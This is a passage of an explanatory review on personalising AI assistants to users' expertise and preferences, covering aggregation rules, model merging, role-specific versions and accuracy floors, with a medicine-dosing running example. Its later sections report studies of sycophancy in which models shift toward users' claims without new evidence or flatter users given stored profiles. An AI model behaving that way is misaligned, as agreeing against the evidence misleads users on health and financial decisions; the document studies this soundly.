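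Three options are not the only solution. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied two-way comparisons from the same person will also reveal that person's weights. In the example, two would already help, because a rater who prefers the technical answer to the plain one will nearly always prefer it to the halfway one too. But a realistic reward model has a great many features, and the number of comparisons has to grow with them. In early 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

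A developer who wants only the average ranking, not each person's weights, needs less data. The same paper proves that the number of times each person must repeat a comparison grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two options, so making the gap ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of repeats.

Raters can also supply other kinds of information. Some disagreement arises only because people must choose between answers they consider equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether repeating questions and letting people abstain can separate this from lasting differences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) add the time a person takes to choose in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network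 behind language models, cannot always adapt correctly to a new person from two-way choices alone, and that response times supply the missing information.

Response time would be a risky signal of expertise, because a pharmacist who sees an obvious error in one answer and a parent who doesn't check the answers may both choose quickly.

### Other rules for a single policy

A developer who knows the groups but can't tell which one a user belongs to still has to give everyone the same policy. The developer could choose that policy by the max-min rule, which maximises the value to the worst-off group rather than the average value. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the value it loses by not getting the policy that suits it best.

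Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that each answer should appear about as often as there are people who like it best. Votes on pairs don't show exactly how many people that is, but they do set a limit. If an answer gets 45 per cent of the votes against its strongest opponent, at most 45 per cent of people can like it best. Kim and colleagues call this limit u, and set

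probability of answer y = u(y) / (sum of u over all answers)

In the medicine example with 55 per cent novices, u is 0.55 for the plain answer and 0.45 for each of the others if raters always pick the answer they value more. The table compares the rules with pooled training.

| Rule | Answers given | Value to a novice | Value to an expert | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Plain | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
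| Max-min | Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Smallest largest regret | Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Proportional | Plain 38%, middle 31%, technical 31% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Max-min and regret both select the middle answer here because each group values its favourite answer at 1. Adding 2 to every value for experts switches max-min to the plain answer, as shown earlier. Regret still selects the middle answer because it depends only on differences in value within each group.

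But regret depends on how consistently each group chooses. If the experts have a b of 10 and the novices a b of 1, a developer who infers the strength of people's preferences from their choices will think that experts have ten times as much to lose. The technical answer then has the lowest maximum regret of the three. In tests with simulated groups, Chidambaram and colleagues' rule lowered the maximum regret from 3.18 under ordinary training to 1.73 on the opinion polls, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on a set of invented personalities.

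Both groups do worse under the proportional rule than they would if the assistant always gave the middle answer. The rule can't account for this because it uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. Its main advantage is that small groups keep some influence and no group can easily take control. A group that makes up 20 per cent of raters can't push its favourite answer above 60 per cent, even by voting dishonestly.

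Kim and colleagues tested their rule on preferences about expertise, using GPT-4.1 to make the comparisons and sort the answers. To measure how well the policy served the least represented group, they divided the frequency of that group's favourite answer by the group's share of the population. The ratio was only slightly higher under their rule (0.14) than under direct preference optimisation (0.13). They suspect that sorting errors hid part of the effect.

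Proportional influence may be reasonable for matters of taste, but it would be a bad rule for facts. If a tenth of raters wrongly believe that ibuprofen and paracetamol must never be taken together, the assistant would tell about one user in ten the same thing, including some who know this is false.

### Merging separate models

Personalized Soups, a method from 2023, avoids training a new model for every kind of user. The developer trains one model for each simple preference, then averages the models' parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training:

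merged parameters = λ₁ × (parameters of model 1) + … + λₙ × (parameters of model n)

The weights λ add up to 1, and the developer can change them without further training. Dong and colleagues describe the data as having three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), with two opposite preferences on each. On expertise, the two preferences were for an elementary level and an expert level. Six models therefore cover eight combinations, and a fourth dimension would need only two more models to cover sixteen.

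Merging suits expertise better than most of these methods because the level can be set for each request rather than for each person. The pharmacist could choose the expert level for a question about ibuprofen and the elementary level for one about tax. But the developer has to choose the dimensions in advance, and "trusts official sources" was not one of them. A halfway setting also may not suit someone with intermediate knowledge, because averaging two models' parameters is not the same as averaging their answers.

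Later researchers have reused the Soups dimensions to test other methods. Dong and colleagues did so in their comparison, and Kim and colleagues did so in their work on expertise. Dong and colleagues warn that the data exaggerate disagreement. The designers gave the simulated users opposite preferences, so these users disagree about every pair of answers. In a dataset of real people's choices between summaries, the five most active raters each agreed with the majority 81 to 87 per cent of the time, which leaves much less for personalisation to improve.

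Keeping many variants also takes fewer resources than it used to. Developers can now store a variant as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a shared model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor.

### The case for personal preferences

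Gârbacea's June 2026 paper makes the general argument for these methods, which is that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist and produces answers that satisfy everyone only partly. Gârbacea responds to the objection that current assistants are good enough by arguing that users who seem satisfied have never tried an assistant that fits them, and that overall satisfaction can hide a minority whom the assistant serves badly every time.

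One of Gârbacea's own examples does not describe an assistant that suits nobody. If 60 per cent of raters want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, training favours directness, which fully satisfies the majority. The example is still a good reason to personalise for the minority.

Gârbacea also calls personalisation a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that people with unusual preferences gain and nobody else loses, and cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text, as support. This is too optimistic as a general claim, because Dong and colleagues found losses in safety and reasoning, and Eldagla and colleagues found no gain for the people they studied. The argument is strongest for preferences that a user can state or set directly, such as the level of an explanation, because the developer doesn't have to infer them from a few choices.

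### Fitting a person's mistakes

A method that learns exactly what each person prefers will also learn preferences that rest on mistakes. In the earlier example, the parent could recognise little of the difference in accuracy between the two answers and preferred the clearer one by 0.6 points, while the pharmacist preferred the more accurate one by 0.8 points. If the developer pools votes from equal numbers of parents and pharmacists, the more accurate answer wins about 52 per cent of them, and everyone gets it. Fitting a separate reward to each person would give the parent the less accurate answer, so pooling protects the parent here by including people who know more.

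Experiments on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, suggest that this risk is real. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with a doubtful claim. Adding a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Adding long, impersonal text lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

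The users were invented, and the profile was part of the prompt rather than a training reward. But PLUS creates a similar profile, and Nam and colleagues put it into GPT-4o's prompt in much the same way. Training on a user's own choices could have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if the user likes being corrected.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that people's choices favour agreement only weakly on average. In three datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. A pooled reward would therefore have only a slight bias towards agreement, whereas a personal reward for someone who always wants agreement would reflect that preference at full strength.

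Gârbacea accepts part of this objection and would personalise the tone, format and level of an answer but not its accuracy. Reward features are one way to do this, since developers can add their own, such as factual accuracy, as Barreto and colleagues note. A developer could take the accuracy score from pharmacists or an automatic check, give it the same weight for everyone, and let each user's choices set only the other weights. In the example, the more accurate answer would then outscore the other by one point for the parent as well.

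It is hard to tell which features of an answer are matters of taste. A parent who chooses confident answers because they seem more likely to be true will appear to like a confident tone for its own sake. Giving the parent that tone does no harm when the answer is certain, as with the dose on a medicine packet, but when the evidence is uncertain, the assistant would be hiding the uncertainty from someone who wanted the truth.

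## Separate assistants for different people and roles

With the methods in the last two sections, a developer keeps one assistant and tries to work out who is using it. The developer could instead offer several assistants, each with its own default behaviour. If the pharmacist opens one for clinicians and the parent opens one for the public, the developer knows something about each of them before they type the same question about ibuprofen and paracetamol.

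### Standards for each role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating combined preferences as the target of training. They begin by noting that when developers ask raters which of two responses follows an instruction better, the raters judge how good each one is as a response of that kind, not what would be best for themselves or for society.

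These judgements can differ. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a fair measure of enjoyment, but the developer shouldn't rely on them to decide whether to release the model, because they leave out the people who own the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. They make a similar point about harm. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a model that learns from their votes won't avoid it, so it may be better to choose raters from the group that the insult targets, who also tend to know more about its effects.

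Even if these developers had asked the right people the right question, they would still have had to compare how much different people gain and lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this takes a moral judgement that the preferences can't supply, and that argument applies to a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that satisfying everyone's preferences at once is too complex a calculation for any central planner, and that no developer has an incentive to build a system that is equally benevolent to all. These two objections concern a single powerful system that manages much of society, and have little force against the chatbot.

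Their alternative is for the people affected to negotiate standards for each role, which is fairly easy to imagine for a narrow job. Pharmacists, patients and regulators could probably agree that a system for checking prescriptions should flag every dangerous interaction and give its source.

The role of a general-purpose assistant is much vaguer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant that doesn't assume it knows what people want or that a preference in one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, such an assistant helps the person understand it without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the person's values, which may matter more than an immediate request, and refuses to help anyone harm others.

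This standard would stop an assistant from assuming that a pharmacist wants technical answers about tax. But it doesn't determine whether to open with the dose, the exceptions or the mechanism when the assistant knows nothing about the user. The same standard also applies to everybody, so developers could stop training on average preferences and still build one assistant for all users.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train such an assistant on people's judgements about ideal assistance, so somebody still has to combine conflicting judgements, but the conflicts may be milder. For example, a pharmacist and a parent who want different answers could easily agree that an assistant should find out which answer a person needs.

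If people still can't agree on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say developers could use standards that people would hypothetically accept, although this gives a lot of power to whoever works out what those are. They add that when a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. That works well for disagreements about tone or detail, but not for the sceptic's disagreement about medicines, because the teenager would suffer if the sceptic's assistant gave bad advice.

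### Assistants for communities

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues for many locally governed systems. It rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and no bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one set of beliefs and values. It compares this axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. Without the convergence axiom, disagreement lasts, and societies have to manage it through conventions, courts and negotiation.

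In support, Leibo and colleagues cite research on disagreements that persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They also point to traditional skills that people learn from their culture without understanding why those skills work. They conclude that standards of evidence depend on culture, as other norms do, and that the distinction between fact and opinion is less useful than it seems.

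This goes too far for the medicine question. Communities can differ over whether to trust a regulator, but the dose of paracetamol that damages a person's liver doesn't depend on their community. Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values or worldviews. Much of the disagreement between experts and novices is of the first kind, so their argument is stronger for differences in values than for differences in expertise.

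Leibo and colleagues also argue, without relying on their rejection of the axiom, that a single system for every context would be bland even if it had all the abilities each context required. A model often receives only the text of a request, so it can't tell whether the user is in a quiet library or a busy casino. Its designers therefore choose behaviour bland enough for the least forgiving setting. For example, a mildly offensive joke might be fine in a tool for comedy writers but unacceptable in corporate technical support.

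Averaging can have the same effect. Suppose the joke is worth 1 to someone writing comedy and −10 to someone who needs technical support. Telling it lowers the average value once support requests make up more than about 9 per cent of the total. Almost everyone could then get a duller answer for the sake of a few. This can happen even if users have the same tastes, because the same person may want the joke when writing comedy but not when asking for technical support.

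However, the blandness comes from missing information, and a universal assistant that knew the setting could tell the joke when it was welcome. Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. The first is to give systems more of this information, such as the user's region and social role, which would also help a universal assistant. The others are that communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share the decisions.

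Leibo and colleagues allow for a shared base model, whose provider would maintain basic safety limits while other developers adapted the model to each setting. They note that information about a user's setting is often personal, and suggest protections such as processing it on the user's own device.

Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that norms vary between communities, but researchers can study rigorously how communities learn, adapt and resolve conflicts. This explains how groups with different assistants might live together, but not whether a community that rejects official medicine may have an assistant that gives the wrong dose. They would require communities to respect "broader societal constraints", but much depends on what those constraints are and whether people with different assistants would still agree on basic facts.

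A community also rarely consists of one type of user. Some people who distrust official medicine are trained nurses, and others have never read a medicine leaflet. An assistant trained on their average preference would have the original problem on a smaller scale. The teenager with the fever may not even share the family's distrust.

### Settings for evidence and uncertainty

Users could instead state what kind of answer they want, whatever community they belong to. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists ten challenges in delivering knowledge through an assistant. These include when to decline a question, how many viewpoints to cover, how much to hedge, how to interpret an ambiguous request and when to direct the user to a better source. The best answer can also vary by user. The best advice on making a secure password, for example, depends on whether the user is an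 ordinary consumer, an elderly person or a security professional.

Clark and colleagues describe each user by an epistemic profile:

E = ⟨r, p, t⟩

The number r, from 0 to 1, describes how the user weighs false information against missing information, where 0 means avoiding errors comes first and 1 means covering everything does. The term p ranks possible responses by how the user would like to receive the information, and can leave some pairs unranked. The term t lists yes-or-no choices about features, such as citations, that help the user decide how far to trust an answer.

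The assistant also has a profile, and the problem arises when it is too far from the user's. A universal assistant has only one default profile, so it will be too far from some users unless they all want much the same thing. With separate settings, the pharmacist could choose a high r to see even rare and doubtful interactions, because she can dismiss the false alarms. The parent might prefer a low r, and the sceptic could ask for citations to original experiments. The assistant would not have to guess these preferences from how they type.

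Many users already try to control these things with written instructions. Clark and colleagues studied the instructions that people share in online communities and found elaborate workarounds for each of the ten challenges. People tend to copy these workarounds without evidence that they work. The researchers also reviewed the policies and product features of OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that both companies had partly addressed the challenges. But neither gave users an adequate way to specify such preferences or a tool to check whether the assistant had followed them. Clark and colleagues therefore call for structured controls, with feedback on how each setting changes the answer.

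Choosing good settings requires some of the knowledge that novices lack. A parent who has never seen a false alarm about a drug interaction can't easily judge how many to accept. Citations may also mislead people who don't check them. Clark and colleagues cite a study in which citations increased users' trust even when the citations were random. The sceptic could use the settings to exclude every official source. Clark and colleagues warn that serving users' preferences at the expense of everything else can lead to sycophancy, but developers must still decide which settings to refuse.

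Fixed settings also share the weakness of fixed personal rewards, because expertise varies by subject. A few presets that the pharmacist could pick for each question, such as "explain this to a patient" or "check this for a professional", would be easier to use well than a numerical scale.

### Predicting what the user would produce

A forum post, *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, proposes that a model should predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. If a user asked for an essay on the American Civil War, the model would predict the essay that this user would write after several hours of research.

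The argument for this is about safety. An assistant is an invented character, so there is no fact about how it would really behave, but there is often a fact about what a particular person would do. Perfect autocomplete, the simplest example, would suggest something harmful only if the user was about to type it. The post's author tried a more ambitious version by having Claude Opus 4 draft the post from an outline and some past writing. The drafts were closer to the author's style than the model's usual writing was, but they still needed significant edits.

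The post doesn't address differences in expertise, but amplification would work very differently for experts and novices. A developer could train the simplest kind of amplified model on people's own work instead of raters' pooled votes. But a model that predicted the parent's unaided answer about ibuprofen would give the parent nothing new. With a few more hours, the parent might read the leaflet and call a pharmacist, which would improve the predicted answer. The sceptic might spend those hours on websites that reject official advice, and the model would produce a longer and more persuasive version of the same mistake.

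The imagined situation could also include money to hire experts, but the sceptic would have to choose which ones, and the post acknowledges that hired people have their own goals and may deceive. The right prediction also becomes less clear as the imagined situation gets less realistic. For example, it is hard to say what anyone would write after spending a year on an email to their manager. Amplification seems best suited to people who know what they want to produce but lack the time, such as a pharmacist writing a leaflet, and less suited to people who ask a question because they don't know where to start.

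### Versions for clinicians and patients

By late 2026, developers offered separate versions mainly by occupation, age and some form of security clearance, not by community or standards of evidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* (2026) describes a free version for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. To join, clinicians supply their National Provider Identifier, and an outside company verifies their licence. The assistant searches medical studies and guidelines, cites its sources, and drafts documents such as referral letters and patient instructions. Clinicians can also earn continuing education credits for some questions they ask.

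Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* reports that the product cites only medical sources on healthcare questions. OpenAI tested it on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks with conversations and marking criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 scored higher in the clinician version than on its own, and higher than physicians with unlimited time and web access. This suggests developers can improve an assistant for a profession without building an entirely separate model.

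The result is weaker evidence that clinicians and the public need separate versions, because all the tasks were clinicians' and a parent might benefit from the same search tools and citations. Giving clinicians good answers also may not be enough to improve patients' health. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* describes research on other AI tools for clinicians. A study at Penda Health clinics found fewer documented errors, but a later trial of a system called AI Consult 2.0 found no significant change in treatment failure after 14 days.

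OpenAI does not train its models on what people write in the clinician version. This protects confidential information, but it also prevents a pharmacist's corrections there from directly improving the answers that the parent gets. OpenAI does get expert judgements from its physician advisers, who have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Hospitals and other organisations can use ChatGPT for Healthcare and control their staff's access centrally. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) introduces agents that can operate healthcare software. For the public, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presents a separate space where people can connect their health records and apps. OpenAI began offering it to US users aged 18 and over in July. In the US, a pharmacist and a parent could therefore ask about the fever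 in two different products, and the teenager would be too young for either.

### A version for teenagers

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that launched in August. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they say they are between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Study Mode guides them through problems with questions and small steps. If teenagers seem to be looking for a shortcut through homework, a reminder can direct them to Study Mode. They or their parents can also choose hours when it is on by default.

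The guidance resembles the hints that avoided the harm to exam marks in the Turkish experiment. OpenAI reports promising gains in its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode. But whether someone needs hints depends on what they are trying to learn, not on their age. A 40-year-old retaking school mathematics may need them, while a teenager checking a finished answer may not.

To protect its users, the teenage version also has stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and it should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT if I should get Botox* uses cosmetic treatment to show how responsible advice can change when a child is asking. Age is a sensible basis for these rules, even though a seventeen-year-old may know more about a subject than many adults.

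Estimating age is still difficult. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that age prediction and automatic protections have limits. A teenager misclassified as an adult would miss the protections, while an adult misclassified as a teenager could get homework guidance instead of the answer they wanted.

### Help for verified professionals

Some versions also differ in which requests they will answer. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that help a defender find and fix a weakness also help an attacker exploit it. Verified professionals encounter fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

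| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

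Individuals must show government ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. A specialist testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must be at least a year old, have two testers with relevant certificates and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. Some activities, such as extortion, are forbidden at every level.

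There are similar restrictions in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) describes expanded access to the model GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biological defence and public health.

In these programmes, the developer separates users by their purpose and by whether anyone can hold them to account, so the programmes don't show that experts and novices need different answers. A skilled attacker and a skilled defender may want the same answer and find it equally useful. The developer can't simply ask users which they are, because an attacker has a good reason to lie. A parent asking about ibuprofen has much less reason to pretend to be a pharmacist, so checking licences would be an excessive way to choose the level of an explanation.

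### Licences as a guide to knowledge

A licence is also an imperfect guide to what somebody knows. Suppose 1,000 people ask about medicines, and 100 of them know enough to want the technical answer. Sixty of the 1,000 have a licence, including 50 of the 100 who want the technical answer. As in the earlier example, the right answer is worth 1 to each user and the wrong one 0. Giving everyone the plain answer is therefore worth 0.90 on average. Giving licence holders the technical answer and everyone else the plain one raises the average to 0.94.

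That is an improvement, but half of the experts still get an answer that is useless to them. Asking people which answer they want would do better if the inconvenience reduced its value by less than 0.06. The advantage of a licence is that the user has to prove it only once.

A licence requirement may exclude people who know a great deal. In June 2026, OpenAI's list of eligible clinicians did not include registered nurses or dentists, and clinicians outside the US could not join. A retired pharmacist may no longer have a valid licence, and a patient with long experience of a disease never had one. They can all still use the ordinary assistant, so the exclusion does little harm if that assistant will give a technical answer on request. Exclusion matters more in cybersecurity, where independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access however skilled they are.

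Credential checks can also let in people who lack the relevant knowledge. On Anthropic's Team plan, a verified organisation's access applies to every user, whether or not they work in security, so the organisation's credentials are weak evidence of what any one user knows.

### Groups too small for their own version

Each new version also needs its own design, testing and maintenance. OpenAI, for example, added separate evaluations of how its models respond to users under 18. If a version costs £1 million a year to run and gives each user an extra benefit worth £10 over that year, it is worthwhile only with more than 100,000 users. A shared base model of the kind Leibo and colleagues describe would lower the cost, but small groups would still be the last to get their own version.

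Separate assistants may fail the same groups that lose out when training follows the majority. None of the versions described here is for people who distrust official medicine, and a developer might hesitate to advertise one. Such a version could help them if it explained the evidence without appealing to authority, but it could be dangerous if it simply endorsed their views. People with intermediate knowledge might also find that neither a clinician's assistant nor one for the public meets their needs. For them, a setting in the ordinary assistant is probably more realistic than a separate product.

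### People who are experts in one subject

Separate versions would work badly if each person had to use one assistant for everything. Some existing products avoid this. OpenAI gives clinicians a separate workspace and lets them switch back to their ordinary one, so the pharmacist can ask about ibuprofen in the clinical workspace and tax in the ordinary one. Anthropic lets larger organisations assign access by workspace or role. The pharmacist still has to remember to switch, but switching is easier than changing several settings before each question.

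Expertise varies even within medicine. A pharmacist may know a lot about drug interactions but little about reading X-rays, and their licence gives them access to the same workspace for both subjects. The clinician version also has to write for novices when a pharmacist asks for patient instructions. A specialised assistant therefore starts with a better guess about its users, but it still has to adapt each answer to the request and its reader.

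## What should stay the same for every user

An assistant's developer has to decide how much its answers may differ between users. A pharmacist and a parent can reasonably get different explanations of how to combine ibuprofen and paracetamol, but both should get the same maximum doses for the same teenager.

There is a strong case for giving everyone the same answer. Drugs affect a teenager the same way no matter who asks about them. People also share answers, so a reply about a healthy teenager may reach a grandparent with kidney disease. And the assistant will sometimes misjudge a user's expertise, in which case that user has to rely on the information it gives everyone.

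Shared answers are also easier to correct. If everyone gets the same wrong dose, a pharmacist can notice and report it, and the correction protects parents too. A wrong dose given only to apparent novices reaches the people least able to spot it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a similar problem in older models, which were less accurate for people who seemed less educated. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) adds that a system is harder to monitor when it keeps adapting to each user separately.

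These are good reasons to tell every user the same facts, but much weaker reasons to use the same words, because a parent who can't understand the answer given to the pharmacist gains nothing from receiving it too.

### Wording, selection and assertion

Tailoring can change an answer's wording and depth, which true information it includes, or what the assistant asserts as true. The table shows each kind of change for the medicine question.

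| What could change | Pharmacist | Parent | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and depth | Brief, with technical terms | Plain words | Plain words, with more explanation |
| True information selected | Exceptions, such as kidney disease | Doses and warning signs | How each drug works and its main risk |
| What the assistant asserts | Yes, within the limits on each packet | The same | The same |

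The assistant should make the same claims to every user, with the same confidence, though its wording and depth can vary as long as each person understands the answer. If it tells a pharmacist that the evidence for a drug interaction is weak but tells a parent that the evidence is settled, it has made different claims, even if its advice is identical.

The right answer can still depend on the facts of the case. If the pharmacist asked about an adult with kidney disease, the assistant should give different advice because the patient is different. The sceptic's distrust changes nothing about the patient, so it can affect which reasons the assistant gives but not its conclusion.

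### When leaving something out misleads

What to include is harder to judge, because an answer can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose an answer about paracetamol leaves out the warning that some cold remedies also contain it. A pharmacist already knows this and is not misled, but a parent may conclude that there is nothing else to check.

That conclusion can be quite reasonable. Suppose the parent initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an important exception, and expects the assistant to mention it nine times out of ten if it exists. After an answer that mentions none, the parent should put the chance at

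(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

or about 2 per cent. The parent has reasoned correctly from a true answer to a false belief. A short note that exceptions exist, with an offer to list them, would prevent this.

Omissions can mislead experts too. An assistant answering a pharmacist might leave out that the evidence for a rare drug interaction is weak, on the assumption that any pharmacist already knows this. A pharmacist who doesn't know may then tell patients that the interaction is established. The pharmacist may also trust the answer more because it seems written for a professional.

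An answer is better judged by whether it leaves the reader with a false belief that affects what they do than by whether every sentence is true. The pharmacist and the parent may therefore need different information to reach the same accurate understanding. But the assistant has to guess what each of them already believes, and it will sometimes guess wrong, so everyone's answer should include the warnings that prevent serious harm.

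### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a fixed standard that no user or community could lower. They reject aggregated preferences as the training target, partly because many people hold false or harmful views. Instead, the assistant should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not break these limits to get a better result. If no answer satisfies them all, it should decline.

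Above this floor, they allow a lot of variation. An assistant can adapt its language, formality and assumptions about missing context, such as which country's law applies to a contract. It can also adapt its recommendations to people's values when no external benchmark shows that one side is right and both choices respect the floor. For example, a user's values can affect whether it recommends accepting a small risk to relieve a mild fever, but not the maximum dose it states.

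Kazeev and Phan's idea of honesty covers some omissions, because it rules out answers that are strategically incomplete or distort confidence to win approval. It also rules out lies for the user's own good. A system trained only on outcomes might learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits, because patients who expect more from a treatment are more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan would let the system adjust only the framing, emphasis and timing of information, as an honest clinician does. This doesn't fully settle the case of the cold remedy, since a parent may stop reading before the warning.

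One objection is that people disagree about what counts as accurate. PRISM participants, for example, asked for truthful answers but meant different things by "truthful". Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part of it can be judged by something other than popularity. For example, accuracy depends on whether a claim matches reality, and honesty can be checked by comparing what the model says with its own probabilities.

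This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy is just another preference, but somebody still has to judge what is true. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but a drug's long-term effects may take decades to emerge, and the assistant has to answer before then. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) describe how the choice of judge matters in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. A strict assessor might accept only peer-reviewed evidence as a good reason for a model to change its position, while another might also accept lived experience or Indigenous knowledge.

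A developer can reduce the problem by asserting less when the evidence is weaker and expressing the same uncertainty to everyone. Kazeev and Phan would also publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities could challenge it. Neither step would satisfy someone who rejects medical trials altogether, but that person could at least see which evidence the developer relied on.

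Lawfulness is a less stable part of the floor, because laws differ between countries and some governments require models to endorse particular claims. If a required claim is false, no answer can be both lawful and accurate. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge this and say developers must either obey or leave the market. When a law only requires silence, they would have the assistant say it has left something out, if the law allows that.

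### Who sets the bounds

Kazeev and Phan mainly discuss what the limits should be, while Kirk and colleagues focus on who should set them. Their framework has three tiers:

1. The provider of the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence.
2. The provider of the model or of an application built on it may add its own rules, such as a requirement to present several viewpoints on contentious topics.
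3. Users choose what they want within those limits.

No one can use a lower tier to override a higher one. For example, a pharmacist could ask for technical answers but could not remove a company's rule that every answer about medicines must include the maximum dose.

The two proposals treat false statements differently. A wrong claim about paracetamol is often legal, so under Kirk and colleagues' framework, accuracy could depend on whether a company adopts an optional rule. Kazeev and Phan would require accuracy of everyone. A regulator could combine the proposals by placing accuracy in the first tier, but would then need a way to settle disputed facts.

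Kirk and colleagues did not specify which rules belong in which tier, beyond what the law already requires. A later paper, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), still treats the right bounds, and who decides them, as an open question.

### Adapting to beliefs instead of knowledge

Sycophancy can be understood as adapting answers to what users believe rather than what they know. The assistant can skip the definition of an NSAID if the parent already knows it. But if the parent believes that ibuprofen and paracetamol react dangerously together, the assistant should address that belief without confirming it. Agreement is fine when the user is right, and an expert's objection is a good reason to recheck the answer, but the assistant shouldn't change an answer only because the user wants a different one.

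Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how models respond when users demand agreement. They wrote 198 short conversations about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In each, a user made a claim while asking for guidance, then insisted on a stronger version without new evidence. In one example, a user wants to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency and responds to a warning with "Just confirm I should do this."

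Three independent annotators compared each model's second reply with its first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4 per cent of a smaller set of 100. The annotators judged that there were good reasons for 18.4 per cent of Claude's revisions and 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's. Both models moved least on factual claims that could be checked and most on personal and professional matters.

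Vishwarupe and colleagues present the study as an illustration, and the figures probably overstate the problem. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so the models were sometimes right to move towards the user's view. The users never supplied new evidence, so the models rarely had a good reason to revise their answers. Still, the pattern suggests that a common standard of accuracy is easiest to maintain for questions like the maximum dose, and harder for advice about whether to treat the fever at all.

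### Whether stored profiles make it worse

An assistant with a memory may have information about a user's beliefs before the user says anything. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without information from each student's conversations. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

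Adding a short profile based on the student's conversations raised sycophancy by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. For the three models that changed, the full conversations had smaller effects of 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. Even without any information about the user, the models were sycophantic in 30 to 73 per cent of replies, so removing the memory would not solve the problem.

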